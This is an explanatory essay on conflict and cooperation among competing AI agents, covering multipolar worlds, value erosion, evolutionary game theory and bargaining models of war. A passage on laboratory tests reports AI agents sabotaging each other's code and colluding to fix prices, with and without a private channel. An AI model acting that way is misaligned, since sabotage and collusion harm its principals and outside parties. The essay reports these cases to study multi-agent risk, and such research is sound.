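# Conflict and cooperation among many competing AI agents, and what they mean for long-run value

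## What does it mean for many AI agents to compete, and what is at stake?

AI agents compete when they act for different owners, or for goals of their own, and vie for things such as money, computing power, territory and influence. Researchers study this competition because a future with many powerful agents could be very different from one controlled by a single agent. With many agents, the outcome might depend less on what any one of them wants than on which kinds of agent win.

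An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by a loop in which the system plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent under this definition. A chess engine has the loop but can only play chess, whereas newer agents can attempt almost any task that can be done on a computer. An agent's principal is the person, firm or government it acts for.

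### One power or many

In a multipolar world, many agents hold power and none can overrule all the others. The opposite is a singleton, a single agent or authority that can settle every major coordination question in the world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. It may also contain any number of agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does. The test is whether one enforceable set of rules binds all the agents, so even five agents do not form a singleton if they cannot restrain one another.

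Some writers expect many agents to share power, largely because of cost. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task humans routinely do) may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and the number of specialized agents grows. Shared communication protocols then let these agents find and use each other's skills. Eric Drexler described a similar system in 2019, made up of many AI services with bounded tasks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the vast cost of training one model over millions of instances, which increases the number of agents further.

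It is less clear how far this supports a multipolar world. The patchwork argument relied partly on single models having uneven abilities. Models have improved quickly since, although Reid and colleagues still described their abilities as "jagged" in August 2026. More importantly, a million copies of one model that all work for one company may amount to a single power. Tomašev and colleagues themselves observe that copies could coordinate more easily than people do. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually emerge.

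### What counts as competition

The word "competition" covers evolution, war, markets and the spread of ideas. No definition fits them all neatly, so the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a loose set of ingredients. There must be some search over strategies, either because the competitors plan or because they vary and the less successful ones drop out. Something must be scarce. There must be agents on both sides, which rules out two colliding boulders. Winning must add to later power, so that success compounds. A contest of pure chance doesn't count either, because no strategy does better than any other.

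Two fleets of trading agents might bid for the same limited computing capacity. Each owner tries out bidding rules and keeps those that earn the most. The fleet that wins this month can run more agents next month, and so has more money to bid. These conditions are enough for the fleets to compete, even if neither owner wishes the other harm.

The compounding matters most over long periods, because it can change the whole world in ways that people may not want. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has produced and almost no one would have chosen, and offers agriculture as a precedent. Farming fed more people than foraging did on the same land, so farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were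 worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether to farm. Assadi does not object to competition as such. A government that lets firms compete for customers, for example, has chosen that competition for a purpose and can end it.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong, which call for different remedies. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Everyone would gain from a deal, so the difficulty is making one that holds.

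A harder case is the growth-only agent, which wants only resources and expansion, for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts". A growth-only agent has no reason to sign a treaty under which both sides expand more slowly and waste less, because it is not saving the resources for anything. It is a limiting case and does not describe any existing system, but it matters because it casts doubt on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power.

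### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the specialised models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

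Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but who could still all gain by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. This includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. Making agents perfectly obedient does not remove the problem. If their principals want incompatible things, the agents may fight because each serves its principal faithfully.

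Collusion is cooperation where outsiders have good reason to want competition, as when sellers fix prices. Cooperation among agents therefore does not always benefit everyone else.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the notice that accompanied the scheme, said in February 2025 that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge. Eighteen months later there were laboratory examples of all three. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of the company's Claude models. Groups of 80 agents, told to build a computer game together, proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code. With two of the older models, many of the changes clashed and the agents abandoned them. Three agents told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, sabotaged each other's work, though with the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of such episodes ended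 in a truce. Agents playing rival sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny without one. The settings were artificial, and all the agents were Claude models, which tend to act alike. Still, Anthropic thinks it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber all those involving humans before anyone understands how to make those between agents go well.

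### Whose labour, whose values

More than jobs is at stake. Carlsmith distinguishes three things that usually come together in a human worker: the labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. If a parent hires a security guard to protect the children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values, even while they are asleep and doing nothing.

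Carlsmith expects that, once technology has gone as far as it can, biological humans will be the most efficient choice for almost no job. Some people might still prefer a human priest or poet, but they would need an income to pay for one. Human labour would therefore be outcompeted, but human values would not necessarily be. AI agents could act for people as the guard acts for the parent, who does not have to be the stronger of the two. The agents could earn, bargain and defend on people's behalf, and people could spend the proceeds on whatever they care about.

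This picture is somewhat too simple, as Carlsmith admits. It assumes that agents faithfully pursue their principals' aims, and ensuring this is the unsolved problem of AI alignment. It also assumes that people keep their claim on the proceeds after they stop contributing any work. Even if both assumptions hold, an agent's values may still put it at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie, or that must keep fragile human bodies alive, has fewer options or more expenses than a rival without those concerns. Improving the quality of its work does not fully remove that difference.

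### What there is to lose

Long-run value is whatever would make the distant future worth having for its own sake, as opposed to whatever helps an agent reach that future. Carlsmith's examples include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives more everyday examples, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport.

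People disagree fundamentally about such lists. Someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters need not regret the loss of dancing, as long as future minds are happy. Someone who thinks beauty matters in itself may see some value in a beautiful galaxy with nobody in it. A few writers value strength and growth for their own sake, and they would not see a world of agents that pursue only growth as a loss.

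Two of Bostrom's scenarios show where the disagreements matter. In one, competition favours minds that hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, until a technologically advanced civilisation contains no conscious beings. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, and anyone who thinks value depends on experience will agree that it is a catastrophe. In the other, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive toil, because nothing else pays. This scenario is harder to judge because, as Assadi notes, selection for good digital workers might make them enjoy their work more or make them more afraid of underperforming.

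The general worry is value erosion, in which competition gradually eliminates aims and traits that matter but do not help their holders win. Assadi thinks value erosion could plausibly ruin humanity's prospects permanently, but leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be.

### A game and an equation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows what a player earns from each combination of choices.

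| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is the simplest form of negative-sum competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they keep this order and the average of the highest and lowest payoffs (here 2.5) stays below the reward for mutual cooperation. The second condition ensures that players who meet repeatedly cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

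The game describes one meeting. Replicator dynamics describe a whole population, by the rule that a type's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Let *p* be the share of cooperators, *w* the average payoff of a cooperator, and *m* the average payoff of everyone. The cooperators' share in the next round is

*p′* = *p* × *w* / *m*

and when the changes are small, a differential equation gives nearly the same path:

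d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*w* − *m*) / *m*

Suppose that half of a very large population cooperates, the other half defects, and everyone meets a partner at random. Cooperators earn 3 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages 1.5. Defectors average 3, from equal chances of 5 and 1. The population's average is 2.25, so the cooperators' share falls from 1/2 to 1/2 × 1.5 / 2.25, or 1/3. In the next round the average payoff is about 1.89. Defection keeps spreading because it earns more, and the average payoff keeps falling, until hardly anyone cooperates and the average approaches 1.

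The equation doesn't require genes or birth. An agent's share can grow because its owner makes more copies of it or because other developers imitate it. But the equation tracks only shares, which can fall even when absolute numbers don't. Bostrom distinguishes agents that lose their resources and die out from agents that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. Both appear in the equation as a shrinking share, though the difference between them may matter greatly for long-run value.

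A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its former state after a small invasion by any other type. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into wide use in 1973. If E(A, B) is what type A earns against type B, then type A is stable when, for every other type B, either E(A, A) is greater than E(B, A), or the two are equal and E(A, B) is greater than E(B, B). Defectors are stable because, against a defector, another defector earns 1 and a cooperator earns 0. Cooperators are not stable, since a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, more than the 3 that another cooperator earns.

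The clause about equal payoffs guards against drift. Suppose two newcomers earn 2 when they meet and every other pairing earns 1. A lone newcomer earns the same as everybody else, so nothing drives it out. Once a second one appears, the two can earn more by meeting each other, and their type can spread.

The grim result for cooperators also depends on the set-up, in which strangers meet at random and nobody can respond to how a partner behaved before. Other rules for meeting change the payoffs, and much of the dispute about long-run value is about what belongs in the payoffs. One side, whose best-known statement is an essay by Scott Alexander, fears that competition removes every value that does not help an agent win. If kindness uses resources and brings none in, kind agents gain less than the average and their share shrinks towards zero. The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies that competition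 itself produces cooperative values, because groups that trust each other and punish cheats do better than groups that do not. On a third view, good values survive only if someone restrains some kinds of competition, for instance by preventing the creation of growth-only agents. Carlsmith holds a milder version of this view, in which the best futures would need a good deal of such restraint, but a world of growth-only agents could be really bad or might turn out tolerable. Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a singleton could impose the restraint, but acknowledges the risk that a singleton that goes bad would ruin the whole civilisation.

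## Why can cooperation rise and collapse repeatedly in a large population?

Cooperation can spread when agents meet repeatedly, because each can decide whether to help based on how the other behaved before. It can collapse because, once nearly everyone cooperates, agents that never retaliate do just as well as agents that do. If the retaliators become rare, agents can gain by defecting. Much of the theory of this cycle comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play the game many times.

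### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Axelrod set out to compare strategies for the repeated game by inviting experts to submit programs that would play one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 62. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous round. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) points out that the entrants to the second tournament knew tit-for-tat had won the first and were trying to beat it.

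Axelrod thought successful strategies had four properties, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists as niceness (never defecting first), readiness to retaliate, forgiveness of a partner who reforms, and clarity. Tit-for-tat has all four, yet it cannot outscore its partner in any match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won by scoring well with partners that were willing to cooperate. In a field of programs that always defected, it would have come last. Its success depended on the mix of strategies it played against, and that mix keeps changing in an evolving population.

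### One cycle in numbers

Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and every match lasts ten rounds. The population contains tit-for-tat players, constant defectors and unconditional cooperators. The table shows what each type earns from a whole match.

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
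| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat loses the first round to a defector and then defects in the other nine, so it scores 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 and the defector scores 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

If a share *x* of a population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, a tit-for-tat player earns 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) on average and a defector earns 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*). Tit-for-tat does better when *x* is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Below that level, its players rarely meet each other, and they earn one point less against a defector than another defector would. Above it, the 30 points each earns from meeting another tit-for-tat player outweigh those losses, and they spread until no defectors are left. The average payoff rises from about 10, when almost everyone defects, to 30.

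Now an unconditional cooperator appears. It earns 30 against everybody, the same as tit-for-tat, so selection neither favours nor removes it, and its share drifts up or down by chance. Nobody is defecting, so the population can lose its willingness to retaliate without any immediate drop in scores.

A population with many unconditional cooperators is vulnerable to defectors. If *y* is the share of unconditional cooperators, a lone defector earns 50*y* + 14(1 − *y*), while everyone else earns 30. The defector earns more than the others when *y* is above 4/9.

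Crossing that line does not always bring a full collapse. Defectors exploit unconditional cooperators in all ten rounds but tit-for-tat players only in the first. Unconditional cooperators therefore disappear faster, and defectors may run out of them to exploit while many tit-for-tat players remain. Under replicator dynamics, if a tiny group of defectors enters a population with two-thirds unconditional cooperators, it grows for a while and then dies out, leaving unconditional cooperators at about 16 per cent. A group that small takes over completely only if unconditional cooperators already exceed 8/9 of the population. In that case, tit-for-tat falls below 1/17 before it can recover, and the population returns to where it began.

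### Chance and population size

Replicator dynamics describe a population so large that luck averages out. In such a population, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors always fails, because tit-for-tat can never reach the 1/17 share it needs to spread. In a finite population, a few lucky rounds of copying can push a rare type above this threshold, and sometimes to fixation, where the descendants of one newcomer take over the whole population.

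A newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of *N* agents with probability 1/*N*, so a higher probability means that selection is helping it. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* shows that, in large populations where payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces, selection favours the takeover if the newcomer's barrier is below one third. Tit-for-tat's barrier here is 1/17, well below that threshold. The small-population version of the test shows that, with these payoffs, a population of four agents is large enough for selection to favour tit-for-tat's takeover.

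Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the same three strategies in finite populations with mutation, where agents occasionally switch strategies at random. The population moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Constant defection was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only state in which any agent that switched alone would do strictly worse. Yet the population still cycled, and it could spend practically all its time at tit-for-tat. Mutation keeps the cycle going. Without it, random fluctuations eventually leave a finite population with one strategy permanently, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) explains.

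The worked example helps explain how the population divides its time among strategies. Suppose one agent at a time is copied, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Suppose also that mutations are equally likely to produce any strategy, and so rare that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The chances of a takeover are then roughly as follows.

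| Population | Newcomer | With 100 agents | With 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant defectors** | Tit-for-tat | 4% | 0.07% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Unconditional cooperator | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Unconditional cooperators** | Constant defector | 41% | 40% |

With 100 agents, the tit-for-tat phase is the hardest to leave because only drift can end it. The population spends about 80 per cent of its time there, 19 per cent in defection and 2 per cent in unconditional cooperation. With 1,000 agents, tit-for-tat has no advantage until chance brings it to about 60 players. Its share of the time drops to about 43 per cent, and defection takes up nearly all the rest. Tit-for-tat's share would fall further in larger populations of this kind. Weaker selection makes this threshold easier to reach, so the effect of population size on cooperation depends on the strength of selection.

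The outcome also depends on which mutants can appear. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) defined eight strategies by whether they cooperate or defect on the first move, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of conditions. When a mutation could change only one of the three choices, that range shrank sharply, and constant defection overtook tit-for-tat at much weaker selection. Tit-for-tat differs from constant defection in two choices, so a defecting population could no longer produce it in one mutation. Developers who improve their agents by small adjustments might face a similar limit.

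### What mistakes change

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a very long match with occasional mistakes, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25 points a round, instead of the 3 they would get if they always cooperated.

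After a mistake, an unconditional cooperator playing with tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating at once, and so does its partner, which keeps the cooperator's average payoff close to 3. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn more than tit-for-tat players when mistakes happen, and no longer need luck to spread among them. When Imhof and colleagues added mistakes to very long matches in 2007, large populations with these three strategies settled on constant defection. Their earlier result in favour of tit-for-tat does not hold under those conditions.

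Two other strategies can recover from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability after its partner defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. If two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. A win-stay, lose-shift player also exploits unconditional cooperators, because after defecting against one by mistake it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot drift into a population of such players. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round.

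Whether that weakness lets defection win depends on how much cooperation is worth. In the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up *c* so that its partner gains *b*. Imhof and colleagues found that win-stay, lose-shift prevails over constant defection when *b*/*c* is above 3, or about 3.6 if selection is strong. If tit-for-tat is also present, a ratio of 2 is enough, because tit-for-tat displaces the defectors and then gives way to win-stay, lose-shift.

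Their calculations for 10,000 players, with a cost of 1, also show that too much forgiveness can let defectors take over. At a benefit of 1.5, a generous tit-for-tat that forgave one defection in ten made up 63 per cent of the population in the long run, and constant defectors made up 36 per cent. When it forgave half of all defections, constant defectors made up 98 per cent. At a benefit of 3, win-stay, lose-shift made up nearly all of the population at both rates of forgiveness.

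Win-stay, lose-shift can lose this protection, however, when the payoffs change only slightly. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector among its players earns 5 and 1 in turn, averaging 3, the same as they earn with each other. Once mistakes are taken into account, the defector does slightly better.

### When the payoffs evolve too

The models so far keep payoffs fixed. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let payoffs evolve along with strategies. In their simulations, 100 players met in endlessly repeated donation games. Each player's strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. Mutation could change a player's strategy or slightly change the player's benefit *B* and cost *C*. The rule *B* = γ*C* + *k* linked the two, so benefits could grow only if costs also grew.

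Cooperation soon dominated when only strategies evolved, but it collapsed when payoffs evolved too. In the main case, *B* started at 3 and *C* at 1, with γ = 1.25, which makes *k* equal to 1.75. If *C* rises to 7, *B* rises to 10.5. Two cooperators then earn 3.5 each a round, up from 2, so selection favours the change in a cooperative population. But *B*/*C* falls from 3 to 1.5, and cooperation's resistance to invasion depends on that ratio.

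A cooperator that still cooperates 40 per cent of the time after a partner has exploited it can resist invasion only if its probability of cooperating after mutual defection is below (*B*/*C* − 1) × 0.6. When *B*/*C* is 3, this limit is 1.2, which any probability satisfies. When *B*/*C* is 1.5, the limit is 0.3. As the ratio falls, fewer cooperative strategies and more defecting strategies meet the conditions for resisting invasion. Defectors eventually took over, and the average payoff often fell even though mutual cooperation would have given a higher payoff than ever.

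This danger differs from the drift of unconditional cooperators because every step towards the collapse brings an immediate gain. Two trading partners who depend on each other more closely might likewise earn more and have more to lose from betrayal. Stewart and Plotkin give the example of marine bacteria that share molecules for gathering iron. A mutation that helps a bacterium take up the molecules brings it more iron but also uses more energy.

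The collapse depends on the trade-off between benefits and costs. When benefits could rise while costs stayed the same, cooperation remained stable. Another variant let players who cooperated with a defector recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation still collapsed at first, but the recoverable part then grew until cooperating with a defector gave a higher payoff than defecting back. At that point the players were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and strategies that alternated between cooperation and defection took over.

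### Why no strategy is best everywhere

All these cycles involve frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. A constant defector earns 50 points a match among unconditional cooperators but only 10 among other constant defectors, so it makes little sense to rate the strategy without specifying the rest of the population.

Rock-paper-scissors is the purest case of this cycle. Each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so when one type becomes common, the type that beats it can spread. Suppose a win scores *b*, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. Under replicator dynamics, a disturbed population returns towards equal thirds if *b* is above 1. If *b* is below 1, the swings widen, and each type in turn comes close to taking over. If *b* is exactly 1, the swings stay the same size. *Cycles and Instability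 in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* describes an experiment that tested this difference with people, setting *b* at 0.1, 1 and 3. The equal mix is evolutionarily stable only when *b* is 3.

The three strategies in the worked cycle almost form such a loop, except that unconditional cooperators only tie with tit-for-tat. Deducting a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff for keeping track of partners' behaviour completes the loop. With a deduction of 1 point a match, tit-for-tat earns 29 in a peaceful population where unconditional cooperators earn 30. Strogatz and co-authors (2015) combined a deduction of this kind with mutation in replicator dynamics. For some deductions and mutation rates, the shares of all three strategies rose and fell in a regular cycle that never died out. This cycle doesn't depend on chance, so it can persist in a population of any size.

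Stable cycles don't require copying either. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) compares replicator dynamics with a process in which players choose the best reply to what others have done so far. A cycle that is stable under one process is also stable under the other. Agents that learn from experience could therefore fall into the same cycles as agents that multiply or die out.

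Cleverer strategies may not prevent these collapses. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that when the number of possible strategies is unlimited, every Nash equilibrium can be undermined by some sequence of newcomers. The first newcomer may be harmless, such as an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players. The paper concludes that how players explore new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than their cognitive abilities do.

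### What makes cooperation last longer

Longer matches mainly help cooperation recover, and do less to prevent its collapse. For matches of *n* rounds with the payoffs above, tit-for-tat can spread once its share exceeds 1/(2*n* − 3). Going from ten rounds to a hundred lowers this threshold from 1/17 to 1/197. Defectors start to outscore cooperators once the share of unconditional cooperators exceeds (*n* − 2)/(2*n* − 2), which rises only from 4/9 to 49/99. This second threshold stays below one half for any match length, so defectors can always invade once half the population cooperates unconditionally.

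A small, steady supply of defectors can also help, because small outbreaks of defection remove unconditional cooperators while tit-for-tat is still common. More generally, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that mutation can raise cooperation among individuals who meet repeatedly. But García and Traulsen's results suggest that this benefit may depend on which strategies mutation can produce.

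When more than two agents share a project, cooperation depends partly on memory and group size. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) found that players who remembered more rounds had more ways to keep cooperation stable, especially in small groups. Cooperation also becomes easier if present behaviour changes the next game. For instance, partners who cheat each other today might have less to share tomorrow. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that such links can greatly reduce the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation.

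Some of these supports can weaken as a result of their own success. In the simulations of *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, cooperation took hold while individuals seldom formed links at random. Once most of them cooperated, almost any new link was beneficial, so individuals who formed random links more readily did best. Random links became common, defectors could reach more partners, and cooperation broke down. Retaliation can be lost for much the same reason, because defences against defectors bring little immediate benefit when most individuals cooperate.

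### Foresight, communication and power

The agents in these models mostly follow fixed rules. They do not look ahead, talk to one another or differ in strength, and adding any of these features could change the result.

Foresight can make cooperation harder to sustain. If both players know that the match has ten rounds, one that defects only in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat, 2 points more than by cooperating throughout. Once everyone defects in the tenth round, a player does better by defecting in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The worked cycle avoids this only because it leaves such strategies out. García and Traulsen's matches have an uncertain end, so players can't plan around a known last round. But agents that look ahead could also notice that retaliation was disappearing and act before defectors arrived. A norm enforcer refuses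 to deal with those who break a norm or fail to enforce it, so it would put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage, which tit-for-tat never does.

Communication also has mixed effects. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, every agent carries a visible tag and gains or loses only from others with the same tag. Defectors always do better than cooperators within a tag, but cooperators can escape by switching to a new one. In the version where agents copy each other's behaviour, cooperators stay ahead if *b*/*c* is above (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of tags. The ratio must exceed 3 with two tags, but only about 1.2 with ten. Language-model agents can also exchange promises and explanations, which these tags don't carry, so only experiments can show whether they follow the same cycles.

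Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when one agent is much stronger than the other. Suppose a strong agent earns 4 from mutual defection instead of 1, because its weaker partner can do it little harm. If it defects throughout a ten-round match against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 41, compared with 30 for cooperating, even though the weaker partner retaliates in every round after the first. States have rarely been equals, so cycles in history can have causes other than the drift in these models.

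## Why would capable agents fight when fighting costs both sides?

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. Capable agents may still fight, either because they can't find such a settlement or because they can't trust each other to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) worked out this argument for states, and researchers who study conflict between AI agents have built on it.

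### The deals both sides prefer to war

Fearon's model has two sides, A and B, and a prize such as territory that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Let *p* be A's chance of winning and *c* the cost of war to each side, measured as a share of the prize. War is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *c*, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *c*. The divisions between those two values form the bargaining range.

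Suppose agent A would win a war against agent B with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A then expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Because war would lose them 0.2 in total, both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize to fighting.

So an explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from making a deal that both prefer to fighting, and some familiar explanations don't. One side's expectation of gain isn't enough. If A holds only 0.3 of the prize today, it expects to gain from a war, but B would rather give A another quarter of the prize, bringing its share to 0.55, than fight. The absence of a world government isn't enough either, because the two sides can still make a deal without one.

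The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. It also leaves out leaders who misjudge the costs of war or make other people bear them, as an AI agent could do by fighting with its principal's money.

### Private information and bluffing

Bargaining can fail when one side knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about it. Suppose A is unsure how much a war would cost B. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the cost is 0.1, in which case B would let A have up to 0.7, and a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.3, in which case B would let A have up to 0.9. B would accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. If A demands 0.9 instead, it gets either 0.9 or a war worth 0.5 to it, which averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A therefore does better on average by demanding 0.9, despite the 40 per cent risk of war.

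A learns nothing by asking B what a war would cost it, because B gets the smaller demand by answering 0.1, whether or not that is true. In July 1914, for instance, German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined B would not risk, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself bring war closer.

Secrets can also make the two sides disagree about who is stronger. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will accept no less than 0.5 of the prize and B no less than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Comparing their evidence would bring the estimates together, but it might also reveal a battle plan that works only if it stays secret.

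### Promises that one side would break

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight, if one of them would later gain by breaking a peace deal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat can't prevent this, because it relies on the victim being alive to retaliate.

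An advantage to striking first can remove the bargaining range in the same way. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and war still costs each side 0.1. A will attack unless its share is at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.55, so no split prevents war. Fearon doubts that this effect often causes war by itself, and thinks it more often narrows the range and makes other problems worse.

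Shifts in power may matter more. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9 next period and stay there. Both sides value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a payment of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war settles the division permanently and costs each side 0.1 in every period.

If B fights now, it expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a period, which is worth 3.0 in total. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize for the present period, worth 1. From the next period on, A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period by fighting, so it will leave B no more than 0.2 a period. That later income is worth at most 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 today. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

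A permanent division that gave A a 0.6 share would be worth 6.0 to A and 4.0 to B, while war gives them 5.0 and 3.0. A would promise this division today, but B knows that A would do better by breaking the promise once it had grown stronger. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack.

Waiting is worth 2.8 to B only if B gets the best terms a stronger A would accept. In Fearon's own version, A makes the demands and takes all it can, so B gets nothing after the first period and waiting is worth only 1.0. On those terms, a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.68 is enough to cause a war. A slower rise can be safe. If A's chance went from 0.6 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.84 and then 0.9 in successive periods, B would never do better by attacking. The speed of the rise matters for AI because an agent's abilities might jump with a single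 new model. A rising side might also prevent war by giving up some of the source of its new strength, if it can hand that over reliably.

### Prizes that are hard to split

A third possibility is that the prize can't be divided, as with a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the other two. Rivals can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, so it again depends on a promise that one side may want to break.

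*War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two sides can be uncertain about each other and still reach a deal, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's model may therefore be better at identifying dangerous situations than at predicting which ones will lead to war.

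### What changes with many agents

When war between two sides is costly, there is always some deal that both prefer to fighting. But with three agents, every possible division may leave some pair better off attacking the third. Suppose three equally strong agents share a prize and any two are sure to beat the third. However they divide it, some pair holds two thirds or less. If fighting destroys less than a third of the prize, that pair can attack the other agent and have more to share than before. The victim can always try to tempt one of the attackers away with a better offer.

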